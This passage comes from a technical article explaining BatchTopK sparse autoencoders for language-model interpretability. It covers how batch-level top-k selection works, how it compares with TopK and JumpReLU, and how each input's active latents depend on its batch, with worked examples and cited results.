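# BatchTopK sparse autoencoders and the conversion of batch-level sparsity to fixed thresholds

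## What a sparse autoencoder computes and how it decides which latents fire

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites one internal activation of a larger model as a sum of a few learned directions. Researchers use SAEs mostly on language models, for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a trained network through its internal parts. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced the BatchTopK SAE, one of several SAE designs. During training, it keeps the largest values across a whole batch of inputs. After training, a fixed threshold, normally a single number for the entire SAE, determines which values it keeps.

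### Why researchers decompose activations

When a language model processes text, each layer produces a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or a piece of one). Studying an activation one number, or neuron, at a time works badly because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

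One suspected cause is superposition. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but a network can represent many more features if their directions overlap a little. The overlap does little harm so long as few features are present at once. If networks do this, it should be possible to find a large set of directions such that each activation is a sum of only a few of them. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, note that this is an old problem known as sparse dictionary learning.

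A vector with a few hundred entries can uniquely determine thousands of feature values only if those values are sparse, with nearly all of them zero. Even then, finding them exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. An SAE instead computes an approximation in a single pass. Bricken and colleagues preferred this to more powerful methods partly because it scales to billions of activations, and partly because a stronger algorithm might recover features that the model itself cannot access.

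In early work, Cunningham and colleagues had a language model write a description of each SAE feature from texts that activate it, then predict the feature's activation on other texts from the description alone. By this measure, SAE features were far more interpretable than single neurons, random directions or the output of two standard statistical decompositions, although the advantage shrank in later layers and was minimal in the last.

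### Encoder, selector, decoder

Write $x$ for the input, an activation vector with $d$ entries, and $m$ for the number of hidden units in the SAE, called latents. The SAE performs three steps:

$$z = W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad a = S(z), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder multiplies the input by an $m \times d$ matrix and adds a bias with $m$ entries. The result $z$ holds one number per latent, $z_j$ for latent $j$, and this is the latent's pre-activation. The selector $S$ then keeps some of these numbers and sets the rest to zero. A latent whose value in $a$ is above zero is active on that input, or fires. Finally the decoder, a $d \times m$ matrix with a bias of $d$ entries, turns the surviving values back into a vector of the original size. If $d_j$ stands for column $j$ of the decoder matrix, the last step is simply

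$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\, d_j ,$$

a weighted sum of directions in which most weights are zero. Some papers subtract a bias from $x$ before encoding. That changes the notation only, since the encoder bias can absorb the difference.

In language-model work, $m$ is usually much larger than $d$. For example, Bussmann and colleagues trained an SAE with 12,288 latents on GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 entries. On average, 32 latents fire per input, or one in 384.

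Halving a latent's pre-activation and doubling its decoder column leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so the size of a pre-activation means little until the column's length is fixed. Column length also affects any selector that compares values across latents. Many training recipes rescale every column to length one, which makes $a_j$ the length of latent $j$'s contribution to the reconstruction. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 SAE studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, and they ask researchers to record how the columns are scaled when comparing SAEs.

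### Measuring sparsity and reconstruction

Training adjusts the weights to make the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ small while few latents fire. Using fewer latents generally makes the reconstruction worse, so comparisons between SAEs need to measure both the error and the number of latents that fire.

L0 measures sparsity. It is the number of latents active on an input, or the average of that number over many inputs. The target average is $k$.

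For reconstruction there are two. The normalised mean squared error (NMSE) divides the SAE's error by the error of a trivial guess, the mean activation $\bar{x}$, made for every input:

$$\text{NMSE} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}.$$

An NMSE of zero means a perfect reconstruction, and one means no improvement on the guess. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) use this normalisation in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the OpenAI paper that much later SAE practice builds on. Bussmann and colleagues report NMSE but don't give a formula.

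CE degradation measures how much the language model's cross-entropy loss on text rises when $\hat{x}$ replaces the activation at one layer and the remaining layers run on it. Cross-entropy is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. An error that is small as a distance can still affect something the later layers need, so the two measures may disagree. Gao and colleagues found that at equal sparsity and equal squared error, some SAE designs raised the language model's loss more than others.

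A CE figure is hard to judge on its own. Some researchers express it as a fraction of loss recovered, where 0% is the loss after setting the whole activation to zero. But zeroing an activation at a central site raises the loss so much that almost any reconstruction scores well. The largest SAE of Gao and colleagues, with 16 million latents on GPT-4, recovers 98.2% on that scale, yet it leaves GPT-4 with the loss of a model trained on about a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

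Good scores also don't show that the latents mean anything. An SAE with unlimited latents could reconstruct perfectly with one active latent per input, by devoting a separate latent to every point in the space, but this would teach us nothing. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained SAEs with random baselines in which the encoder or the decoder stayed frozen, and the frozen versions did only modestly worse on cross-entropy. The benchmark *SAEBench* (2025) uses eight metrics because an SAE tuned purely for reconstruction may lose interpretability. These warnings matter less for the conversion of a BatchTopK SAE to fixed thresholds, where the issue is whether two versions of the same SAE behave alike. L0, NMSE and CE degradation measure that fairly directly.

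### Three selectors

The oldest selector in this line of work is the ReLU, which keeps positive values and zeroes negative ones:

$$a_j = \max(0, z_j), \qquad \text{loss} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{j} |a_j| .$$

The ReLU alone does not make the code very sparse, so training adds an L1 penalty (the sum on the right), whose weight $\lambda$ researchers have to tune. The penalty grows with the size of each value as well as the number of nonzero values, so it also shrinks the values of latents that should fire.

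TopK fixes the count directly:

$$a_j = \begin{cases} z_j & \text{if } z_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries of } z,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Exactly $k$ latents fire on every input, and the loss needs no sparsity penalty. Gao and colleagues took this rule from earlier work on k-sparse autoencoders and applied it to large language models.

JumpReLU compares each pre-activation with a threshold:

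$$a_j = \begin{cases} z_j & \text{if } z_j > \theta_j,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A value above the threshold passes through unchanged, and the number of active latents can vary between inputs. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) gives each latent its own positive threshold $\theta_j$, learned during training. The same formula can use one shared threshold $\theta$, as a BatchTopK SAE normally does at inference.

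A made-up example with five latents shows how the rules differ. TopK uses $k = 2$, and JumpReLU uses a threshold of 0.5 for every latent.

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-activations | 2.4, 0.3, −0.8, 1.1, 0.6 | 0.9, 0.2, 0.4, −0.1, 0.1 |
| After ReLU | 2.4, 0.3, 0, 1.1, 0.6 | 0.9, 0.2, 0.4, 0, 0.1 |
| After TopK | 2.4, 0, 0, 1.1, 0 | 0.9, 0, 0.4, 0, 0 |
| After JumpReLU | 2.4, 0, 0, 1.1, 0.6 | 0.9, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

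The other two designs exist because of the small positive values in the ReLU row. Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe a latent whose pre-activation is high when its feature is present and low, but not always negative, when the feature is absent. With a ReLU, this latent sometimes fires when the feature is absent. Lowering the encoder bias prevents this, but it also subtracts the same amount from the genuine activations, making them too small. TopK and JumpReLU avoid this problem because they set the values that fail their test to zero and leave the others unchanged.

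Gao and colleagues tested trained SAEs for the shrinkage. They kept the set of active latents on each input fixed and searched for the activation values that best reconstructed it. These values tended to be larger than the encoder's in ReLU SAEs, but TopK SAEs showed no such bias.

### Latents that stop firing

All of these designs can also produce dead latents, which no longer fire on any input. When the selector sets a latent to zero on an input, the reconstruction error provides no gradient for that latent's encoder weights or decoder direction, so a latent that fires on no input may never recover. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not fired for 10 million tokens, and without countermeasures they saw up to 90% of latents die.

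Bricken and colleagues dealt with the problem by resampling. At intervals they reset the encoder weights of dead units to match data points that the SAE was reconstructing poorly. Gao and colleagues replaced this with an auxiliary loss, which gives the dead latents a task of their own. It takes the error that the live latents leave behind, $e = x - \hat{x}$, and selects the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them. From these alone the decoder produces an estimate $\hat{e}$ of the error. The full loss becomes

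$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha\,\|e - \hat{e}\|^2, \qquad \alpha = \tfrac{1}{32} \text{ in most runs.}$$

The extra term gives the dead latents a gradient that pushes them toward whatever the rest of the SAE fails to capture. It adds about 10% to the training compute. This term and initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder together kept the share of dead latents to 7% in the 16-million-latent SAE.

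The details of the auxiliary loss vary between papers. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) counts a unit as dead after 100 training steps without firing in its GPT-2 runs and after 1,000 in its Mistral runs. It also treats $e$ as a fixed target, so the loss trains only the dead units. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) adapts the same loss to a selector that pools latents from several layers of a model. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found few dead latents in their JumpReLU SAEs without an auxiliary loss. Bussmann and colleagues used the TopK version unchanged for BatchTopK. The auxiliary loss is used only in training and has no role in selecting latents afterward.

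### One input at a time

ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU all determine the active latents from the input alone. In ReLU and JumpReLU, each latent has a threshold that is the same for every input. TopK's threshold varies between inputs, but it depends only on the input's own pre-activations. Gao and colleagues point out that, with the encoder bias removed, a TopK SAE amounts to a JumpReLU SAE whose threshold adjusts to each input so that exactly $k$ latents pass. In the example above, that threshold would lie between 0.6 and 1.1 for input A and between 0.2 and 0.4 for input B.

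Training processes inputs in batches, of 4,096 in Bussmann et al.'s experiments and 131,072 in most of Gao et al.'s. With these three selectors, the batch affects only the weight update, which averages over the errors of all inputs in the batch. Once the weights are fixed, a given activation vector produces the same active latents whether it goes through the SAE alone or with others. People rely on this when they describe a latent by the texts on which it fires.

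TopK is simple but rigid, since an input that carries almost no information gets as many latents as a complicated one. Gao and colleagues listed this among the limitations of their method and wrote that it would be better to constrain the average number of active latents than the number on each token. BatchTopK does so by keeping the $n \times k$ largest values in a batch of $n$ inputs. Because it ranks the pre-activations of several inputs together, the latents that fire on one input can depend on the other inputs in the batch, which is not true of the older selectors.

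## How BatchTopK selects latents across a batch

BatchTopK differs from TopK only in its selector, which chooses $n \times k$ active latents across a batch of $n$ inputs instead of $k$ for each input.

### The training step

Write $z_{ij}$ for the pre-activation of latent $j$ on input $i$. One training step goes as follows:

1. The encoder computes $m$ pre-activations for each of the $n$ inputs, which gives an $n \times m$ table.
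2. The selector flattens the table into a single list, keeps the $n \times k$ largest values unchanged and sets the rest to zero.
3. The values go back to their places in the table, and the decoder reconstructs each input from its own row.
4. The optimizer updates the weights to reduce the squared error, summed over the batch, plus the auxiliary loss for dead latents.

Bussmann and colleagues used 12,288 latents, batches of 4,096 and $k = 32$ on GPT-2 Small. The table of latent activations for each batch therefore has about 50 million entries, of which BatchTopK keeps 131,072.

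As with the other selectors, the reconstruction error sends gradients back only through the kept values. If $L$ is the summed squared error and $d_j$ is latent $j$'s decoder direction, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{ij}} = \begin{cases} -2\, d_j^{\top}(x_i - \hat{x}_i) & \text{if the selector keeps } z_{ij},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The update raises $z_{ij}$ when the remaining error on input $i$ points along $d_j$ and lowers it when the error points the other way. A latent that isn't selected on one input can still learn from other inputs in the batch.

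### The batch cut-off

Sorting the whole list is one way to describe the rule. The same selection comes from comparing every pre-activation with a single number, the batch cut-off $\tau$, which is the smallest value that BatchTopK keeps:

$$a_{ij} = \begin{cases} z_{ij} & \text{if } z_{ij} \ge \tau,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The two descriptions can differ only if pre-activations tie at $\tau$. So within one batch, BatchTopK acts like a JumpReLU with one threshold for all latents and all inputs. Each batch has its own $\tau$ because the threshold depends on the batch's pre-activations.

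The threshold receives no gradient. There is normally a gap between the smallest kept value and the largest dropped one, and moving the threshold within that gap changes neither the selection nor the kept values. The loss therefore doesn't change, and its derivative with respect to the threshold is zero. If the threshold crosses a pre-activation, a latent switches on or off and the output jumps, so there is no derivative at that point. The pre-activation at the threshold does get a gradient, but only because it contributes to its own input's reconstruction.

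This isn't a problem during training, because the budget determines the threshold $\tau$ and the optimizer doesn't have to learn it. The threshold still drifts as the encoder's weights change.

### A worked example

Take three inputs, five latents and $k = 2$, which gives the batch a budget of six.

| Input | Pre-activations | BatchTopK keeps | TopK keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0, 4.0, 3.0, 0.5, 0.2 | 5.0, 4.0, 3.0 | 5.0, 4.0 |
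| B | 2.0, 1.0, 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 2.0 | 2.0, 1.0 |
| C | 3.5, 2.5, 0.8, 0.3, 0 | 3.5, 2.5 | 3.5, 2.5 |

The six largest values are 5.0, 4.0, 3.5, 3.0, 2.5 and 2.0, so the cut-off is 2.0. Three latents fire on A, one on B and two on C. TopK would have kept B's 1.0 instead of A's 3.0.

If the decoder columns are perpendicular and have length one, and each pre-activation is exactly the amount of its direction present in the input, then dropping a value $z$ adds $z^2$ to the squared error. Under these conditions, the exchange lowers A's error by 9 and raises B's by 1, from 0.82 to 1.82, so the total for the batch falls from 10.84 to 2.84.

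In a real SAE the columns overlap, and a larger pre-activation need not reduce the error more. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) introduces Mutual Choice, a selector closely analogous to BatchTopK and developed at about the same time. Ayonrinde treats selection as a matching problem. A batch has room for a fixed number of matches between tokens and latents, and the aim is to pick the matches that reduce the error most. Ayonrinde explicitly assumes that the largest pre-activations contribute most, and calls this the Monotonic Importance Heuristic. Under that assumption, the solution is to keep the largest entries anywhere in the table. TopK solves the same problem with the added restriction that every token gets the same number of matches.

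Ayonrinde acknowledges that the heuristic can fail. A small activation may be critical in a particular context, and latents may have different natural scales. A single cut-off for all latents doesn't account for either possibility.

### When too few pre-activations are positive

The rule assumes that at least $n \times k$ pre-activations are positive. If there are fewer, the result depends on the implementation. Bussmann and colleagues' formula applies the selector directly to the encoder's output. Taken literally, it would fill the remaining places with negative values, although their general definition of an SAE rules out negative activations.

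Other papers state the order of operations. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies a ReLU first and then keeps the largest entries of the flattened table. If there are fewer positive values than places, the remaining places go to zeros, which add nothing to the reconstruction, and the batch average falls below $k$. With $k = 5$ in the example above, there would be 15 places but only 13 positive values, so an average of 4.33 latents would fire per input. The budget is therefore a maximum. If there are enough positive values to fill every place, applying the ReLU first makes no difference.

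A shortage of positive pre-activations is more likely when $k$ is large relative to $m$. In the GPT-2 SAE, at least one pre-activation in 384 must be positive. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) uses BatchTopK on a model that generates molecules, with $k = 64$ and 1,024 latents, so at least one in 16 must be positive. The paper's code tests that the average L0 over a batch equals $k$, and this test would fail if there were a shortage.

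The smallest kept value in such a batch would be zero. Bussmann and colleagues estimate the fixed threshold for inference using only positive values, which excludes these zeros.

### How many latents fire on each input

Bussmann and colleagues plotted the number of active latents per input for one BatchTopK SAE and found that it ranged from one to more than 80. The looser rule allows this variation but does not force it, since a trained SAE could in principle still activate about $k$ latents on every input.

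The plot also has a separate peak at the low end, which comes from beginning-of-sequence tokens. Each one marks the start of a text, and since nothing comes before it, the model's activation there is the same every time. One latent with the right direction can reconstruct that activation, but TopK would still activate $k$ latents on the token.

However, using fewer latents on first tokens frees only a few for the rest of the sequence. The training sequences had up to 128 tokens. With $k = 32$, using one latent on the first token of a 128-token sequence frees 31, or about a quarter of a latent for each of the other 127 tokens. If flexible counts explain why BatchTopK has lower reconstruction error than TopK, most of the benefit probably comes from varying the number of latents among those other tokens.

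Bussmann and colleagues interpret those differences as BatchTopK using more latents for complex inputs and fewer for simple ones. The distribution is consistent with this, but it shows only that the counts vary. They did not report whether the inputs with 80 active latents were the complex ones.

### One constraint for the batch

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, describe TopK and BatchTopK as the same optimization problem under different constraints. Both minimize the squared error. TopK requires $\|a_i\|_0 = k$ for every input $i$, where $\|a_i\|_0$ is that input's L0. BatchTopK requires this only on average:

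$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|a_i\|_0 = k .$$

A standard way to handle a constraint is to add it to the quantity being minimized, multiplied by a number called a Lagrange multiplier. Here the multiplier acts as a price per active latent. In simplified form, BatchTopK has one price $\lambda$ for the whole batch, while TopK has a separate price $\lambda_i$ for each input:

$$\text{BatchTopK:}\quad \sum_i \|x_i - \hat{x}_i\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i \big(\|a_i\|_0 - k\big)$$

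$$\text{TopK:}\quad \sum_i \|x_i - \hat{x}_i\|^2 + \sum_i \lambda_i \big(\|a_i\|_0 - k\big)$$

If the columns are perpendicular, a latent is worth keeping when $z^2$ exceeds $\lambda$, the penalty per active latent. In the worked example, any single $\lambda$ between 1 and 4 produces BatchTopK's selection. To produce TopK's, $\lambda$ has to lie between 9 and 16 for input A and between 0.81 and 1 for input B. TopK thus rejects a latent that would lower A's error by 9 and accepts one that lowers B's by 1. In this idealized setting, $\lambda$ is the square of the threshold, so a shared penalty is equivalent to a shared threshold. For overlapping columns this equivalence is only approximate, and the actual selector never calculates $\lambda$.

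For simplicity, Lubana and colleagues treat the entire dataset as one batch. With ordinary batches, each batch has one multiplier and one cut-off.

In one analysis of what different sparse autoencoder designs assume about text, BatchTopK assumes that the number of active latents at each position is an independent draw from the same distribution, with mean $k$, however far into the text the position is. Yet in the two language models examined, the activations spread over more dimensions as the text went on, which suggests that later tokens need more latents. BatchTopK can give later tokens more latents because it restricts only the average, but its constraint does not favor doing so.

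### Large inputs get more of the budget

A pre-activation grows with the length of the input as well as with how well the input matches the latent. If $w_j$ is latent $j$'s row of the encoder matrix and $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between it and the input, then

$$z_{ij} = \|w_j\|\,\|x_i\|\cos\theta_{ij} + b_j .$$

Ignoring the bias $b_j$, tripling the length of an input triples all its pre-activations. TopK still selects the same latents, because their order within the input stays the same, but the BatchTopK selection can change because it ranks pre-activations across the whole batch. If B's values in the example triple to 6.0, 3.0, 2.7, 0.3 and 0, two of them are among the six largest in the batch, and C drops from two active latents to one.

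This preference makes sense for the squared error, because missing part of a large input leaves a large error. But an activation's length has little effect in many language models, because they apply RMSNorm, which divides the activation by its length, before each attention or feed-forward block. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) swapped either the direction or the length of activations between random pairs of tokens in Qwen3-8B. Depending on the layer, swapping directions disturbed the model's output 87 to 2,560 times as much as swapping lengths.

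Preprocessing can remove the advantage of large inputs. Ayonrinde scaled every input to length one. Lubana and colleagues instead scaled their activations to an average length of one, which preserves the differences in length between inputs.

Naihin and Stambler changed the encoder. Their score is

$$s_j(x) = e^{b}\,\|x\|^{a}\cos(x, w_j) + b_j ,$$

where they first subtract the decoder bias from $x$, and where training sets $a$ and $b$. With $a = 1$ the score grows in proportion to the input's length, as in a standard SAE. With $a = 0$ the length has no effect. They tried one exponent for all latents and a separate exponent for each, then passed the scores through a ReLU and BatchTopK as usual.

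The main experiment used layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, 500 million tokens, 65,536 latents and $k = 80$. All three SAEs had an NMSE of about 0.23, but they differed on sparse probing, which tests how well the single best latent classifies texts by a known property, such as language or topic. Averaged over eight datasets and three training runs, accuracy was 0.667 for the standard encoder, 0.808 with a shared exponent and 0.813 with a separate exponent for each latent. The shared exponent settled at about 0.26, and none of the separate exponents went above 0.5.

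The activation patterns support the explanation that large inputs were taking up the batch's budget of active latents. Naihin and Stambler found 55,789 latents in the standard SAE with no close counterpart in the cosine-scored SAE, and 86% of these latents' activations fell on the quarter of tokens with the longest input vectors. On tokens where the cosine-scored SAE's unmatched latents fired, the standard SAE had 328 active latents per token and the cosine-scored SAE had 122.

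Naihin and Stambler's reconstruction figures for the quarter of tokens with the longest input vectors are less reliable evidence than the probing results. On those tokens, the standard SAE's reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the inputs, and its NMSE was 185, compared with 0.23 overall. Naihin and Stambler attribute the gap to the small variance within that quarter, since the quarter's NMSE is its error divided by that variance. But if both figures come from the same tokens, errors that large on the longest inputs should have made the overall NMSE much higher too.

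They also tested whether the problem is specific to BatchTopK, using shorter runs of 50 million tokens with an L0 of 80. One alternative, AbsTopK, keeps the $k$ values on each token that are furthest from zero, positive or negative.

| Selector | Probing accuracy, standard | Probing accuracy, cosine | NMSE, standard | NMSE, cosine | Dead latents, standard | Dead latents, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
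| BatchTopK | 0.530 | 0.648 | 0.277 | 0.274 | 0% | 0% |
| TopK | 0.731 | 0.802 | 0.359 | 0.289 | 91.7% | 6.1% |
| AbsTopK | 0.690 | 0.827 | 0.364 | 0.308 | 92.4% | 6.2% |

Cosine scoring helped with BatchTopK, TopK and AbsTopK. With TopK and AbsTopK, a large input can't reduce the number of latents selected for other inputs, so competition across the batch explains at most part of the improvement. BatchTopK had the lowest probing accuracy with either encoder, even though it reconstructed best. Its accuracy with the standard encoder rose to 0.667 in the longer runs, so the shorter training may explain some of the gap.

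Cosine scoring has limited benefits. The standard encoder was 3.5 points better at detecting sentiment, and a language model judged about 20% of latents interpretable with either kind of score. On Gemma 2 2B, the probing gain was only 3.4 points. In the deeper layers of three models that use LayerNorm, a different normalization, the advantage disappeared.

A rising batch cut-off can stop latents from training. In one failed variant, Naihin and Stambler let every latent's exponent vary freely at layer 27. Latents that gained an early lead developed larger exponents, which increased their scores on large inputs and raised the cut-off. Other latents fell below it and stopped receiving gradients, and about 43,000 of the 65,536 died within 500 training steps. Defining each exponent as a shared base plus an individual offset cut the final share of dead latents from 83.4% to 0.4%.

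### Large latents and rare latents

BatchTopK can also select a latent because its own activations are large, even if it fires rarely. Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, call this an "activation lottery" and argue that rare, extreme activations crowd out latents that fire often at moderate strength. Their alternative scores each latent based on its activations across the batch, then applies BatchTopK only to the highest-scoring latents.

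On layer 6 of Pythia-160M, a small language model, restricting the pool in this way improved probing accuracy in some settings and produced two to three times as many latents that fire on over 10% of tokens. Ordinary BatchTopK still reconstructed best. These results don't establish that rare spikes were the cause. One of the better scores was the square root of a latent's summed squared activations. This score ranks a latent firing at 100 on 5% of inputs above one firing at 10 on half of them, because the first latent's sum of squares is ten times as large. It therefore favors the kind of latent it was supposed to filter out, although Oozeer and colleagues state the ranking in reverse. They also built a synthetic dataset with known rare and frequent features to test the idea directly, but their restricted SAEs did not train well on it, while BatchTopK explained about 99% of the variance.

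## Why an input's active latents depend on the rest of its batch

Under TopK, input B from the worked example keeps its two largest pre-activations, 2.0 and 1.0, whatever else the SAE processes alongside it. Under BatchTopK it kept only the 2.0, because A and C had larger values that filled the other places. In weaker company B does better. Replace A and C with two new inputs, A′ and C′, and leave B and the budget of six as they were:

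| Input | Pre-activations | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|
| A′ | 1.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.5 |
| B | 2.0, 1.0, 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 2.0, 1.0, 0.9 |
| C′ | 1.2, 0.7, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.2, 0.7 |

The cut-off falls from 2.0 to 0.7, and B goes from one active latent to three, although neither B nor the SAE has changed. If the decoder columns are perpendicular and have length one, B's squared error drops from 1.82 to 0.01.

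### The dependence stated exactly

Call the row of values that the selector leaves for an input, mostly zeros, the input's code. Write $X_{-i}$ for the other $n-1$ inputs in the batch. Then, for fixed weights,

$$\text{TopK:}\quad a_i = f(x_i), \qquad\qquad \text{BatchTopK:}\quad a_i = f(x_i, X_{-i}).$$

The selection rule for the whole table is equivalent to a test on each pre-activation. Let $r_{ij}$ be the rank of $z_{ij}$ among input $i$'s own pre-activations, with 1 for the largest, and let $N_{-i}(t)$ be the number of pre-activations on the other inputs that exceed $t$. Leaving ties aside, latent $j$ fires on input $i$ if $z_{ij}$ is positive and

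$$r_{ij} + N_{-i}(z_{ij}) \le nk .$$

B's second-largest value is 1.0. In a batch with A and C, which together have five values above 1.0, it ranks seventh and the latent stays off. In a batch with A′ and C′, which together have only two, it ranks fourth and the latent fires.

The other inputs in the batch affect only how many of B's top-ranked latents are kept, not the latents' order or the values of those kept. The latents active on B in one batch are therefore a subset or a superset of those active on it in another, and any that differ are the weakest in the larger set. An input whose largest pre-activation falls below the cut-off has no active latents.

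All of the dependence passes through the batch cut-off $\tau$. Once $\tau$ is known, each input's code follows from its own pre-activations.

### How far the cut-off moves

The cut-off moved a long way in the example because the batch had only three inputs. A short calculation gives the typical movement for larger batches.

Let $L_i(t)$ be the number of pre-activations on input $i$ that are at least $t$, and let $\theta$ be the fixed threshold at which $L_i(\theta)$ averages $k$ over all inputs. Let $V$ be the variance of $L_i(\theta)$ across inputs. The mean of $L_i(\theta)$ over a batch of $n$ independent inputs then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{V/n}$. BatchTopK must keep $nk$ values per batch, so its cut-off moves away from $\theta$ until the batch's mean count is $k$.

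The distance depends on how quickly L0 changes with the threshold. If $g$ is the density of pre-activations, pooled over all latents and inputs, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}[L_i(t)] = -m\,g(t).$$

Raising the threshold by a small amount $\delta$ therefore removes about $m\,g(\theta)\,\delta$ latents from an average input. Dividing the batch's surplus by this slope gives the shift:

$$\tau - \theta \approx \frac{\bar{L}(\theta) - k}{m\,g(\theta)}, \qquad \text{SD}(\tau) \approx \frac{\sqrt{V/n}}{m\,g(\theta)},$$

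where $\bar{L}(\theta)$ is the batch's mean L0 at $\theta$. The approximation assumes that $g$ is roughly constant over the distance the cut-off moves.

The density cancels, so a typical input gains or loses about $\sqrt{V/n}$ latents. This number is larger for inputs with many pre-activations near $\theta$ and smaller for inputs with few.

Bussmann and colleagues don't report $V$, but their plot of L0 runs from one to more than 80, so a standard deviation of 20 is a plausible guess. That gives 0.3 latents at $n = 4{,}096$ and 5 at $n = 16$, or about 1% and 16% of an average input's latents when $k = 32$.

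These figures assume independent inputs. Tokens from one text are correlated, because some texts need more latents throughout than others. If every pair of inputs in the batch has a correlation of $\rho$ in L0, the variance of the batch mean becomes

$$\frac{V}{n}\,\big(1 + (n-1)\rho\big).$$

The next table uses the same guess for $V$, with a correlation of 0.1 as a second assumption.

| Inputs in the batch | Latents gained or lost, independent inputs | Latents gained or lost, correlation 0.1 |
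|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 16 | 5 | 7.9 |
| 128 | 1.8 | 6.5 |
| 4,096 | 0.3 | 6.3 |

A larger batch removes almost all of the noise if the inputs are independent. If they all come from one text, enlarging the batch beyond about a hundred tokens hardly helps, because the cut-off adapts to that text and the noise can't fall below $\sqrt{\rho V}$, which is 6.3 here. The same happens in a batch made up entirely of computer code. If an average of 40 latents per token exceed $\theta$ on code, BatchTopK still allows an average of only 32, however many tokens the batch contains.

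When $n = 1$, there are no other inputs, so the count $N_{-i}$ is zero and the test reduces to $r_{ij} \le k$, which is TopK. Input B keeps 2.0 and 1.0 when processed alone, so it has one, two or three active latents depending on the other inputs in its batch. BatchTopK can reconstruct a beginning-of-sequence token with a single latent in a mixed batch, but the same token gets all $k$ when processed alone. Any input also gets $k$ latents in a batch filled with copies of itself. The 20 in the table's first row is the variation in L0 that TopK suppresses.

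### Why this is tolerable in training

Tokens in a training batch are nearly independent. Ayonrinde shuffled the activations before training, as is common, so each batch holds tokens from many unrelated texts. The batch size also stays the same. With 4,096 such tokens, the cut-off should barely vary from one batch to the next, apart from a slow drift as the weights change.

The remaining noise does little damage because it affects latents near the cut-off, which have the smallest values on their inputs and usually matter least for the reconstruction. Bussmann and colleagues trained on a billion tokens, or about 244,000 batches, so a latent that narrowly misses selection on one token will have many other chances to be selected. Training also uses the codes from each step for only one update and then discards them.

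After training, a researcher may run a 20-token prompt and then a document of several thousand tokens, with a batch size that depends on the machine's memory. The tokens in a batch are neighbors from the same text. The researcher now uses the code itself, storing it and comparing it with other codes. Running inputs one at a time would at least make the codes reproducible, but that turns BatchTopK into TopK, and SAEs trained with one of these selectors reconstruct poorly with the other.

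Implementations can make the dependence stronger. *Batch TopK SAE*, the documentation for a Kempner Institute software library, defines `top_k` as the number of values to keep in the entire batch. The average L0 is therefore `top_k` divided by the batch size, so doubling the batch size halves it. With the formula of Bussmann and colleagues, changing the batch size doesn't change the average L0, but it does affect how the active latents are distributed among the inputs.

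### Problems that users have reported

Two sources describe this dependence as a practical problem. The first is *BatchTopK sparse autoencoder over BrainLM token activations*, the model card for an SAE with 4,096 latents trained on the activations of a brain-scan model. According to the card, running the SAE on new data in different batches will not reproduce the activations it had in training. Its developers therefore store a threshold in the same file as the weights and tell users not to recompute the cut-off for each batch. They use the SAE to divide the model's prediction of a person's fluid intelligence into contributions from individual latents, and a latent that the batch has switched off contributes nothing.

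The second case is *MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026), which tested a training method meant to make latents less entangled. To measure how often pairs of latents fired on the same token, Levinson averaged the absolute value of the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables, over about 209 million pairs. Levinson judged batch-dependent firing unsuitable for reproducible counts and used a calibrated threshold for each latent instead.

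Such co-firing counts are likely to be biased as well as hard to reproduce. A lower cut-off makes every latent more likely to fire, so pooling over batches with different cut-offs adds some co-firing unrelated to what the latents represent. This effect should be tiny in large mixed batches, but the differences of interest are also small. Levinson's method lowered the average coefficient by only 0.00017, from 0.00227.

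Neither source measured how many activations change when the batch changes. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) provides indirect evidence from BatchTopK SAEs with 12,288 latents, trained on two versions of GPT-2 Small. For the standard version, the mean squared error with the batch rule averaged 1.160 over three training runs, and the error with a fixed threshold was 1.155 in one of those runs. For the other version, the figures were 1.129 and 1.126. The batch rule therefore seems to have little effect on the average error. Many individual codes could still change, because the cut-off can rise in one batch and fall in the next, and the effects on error can cancel in the average.

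### Problems that follow from the rule

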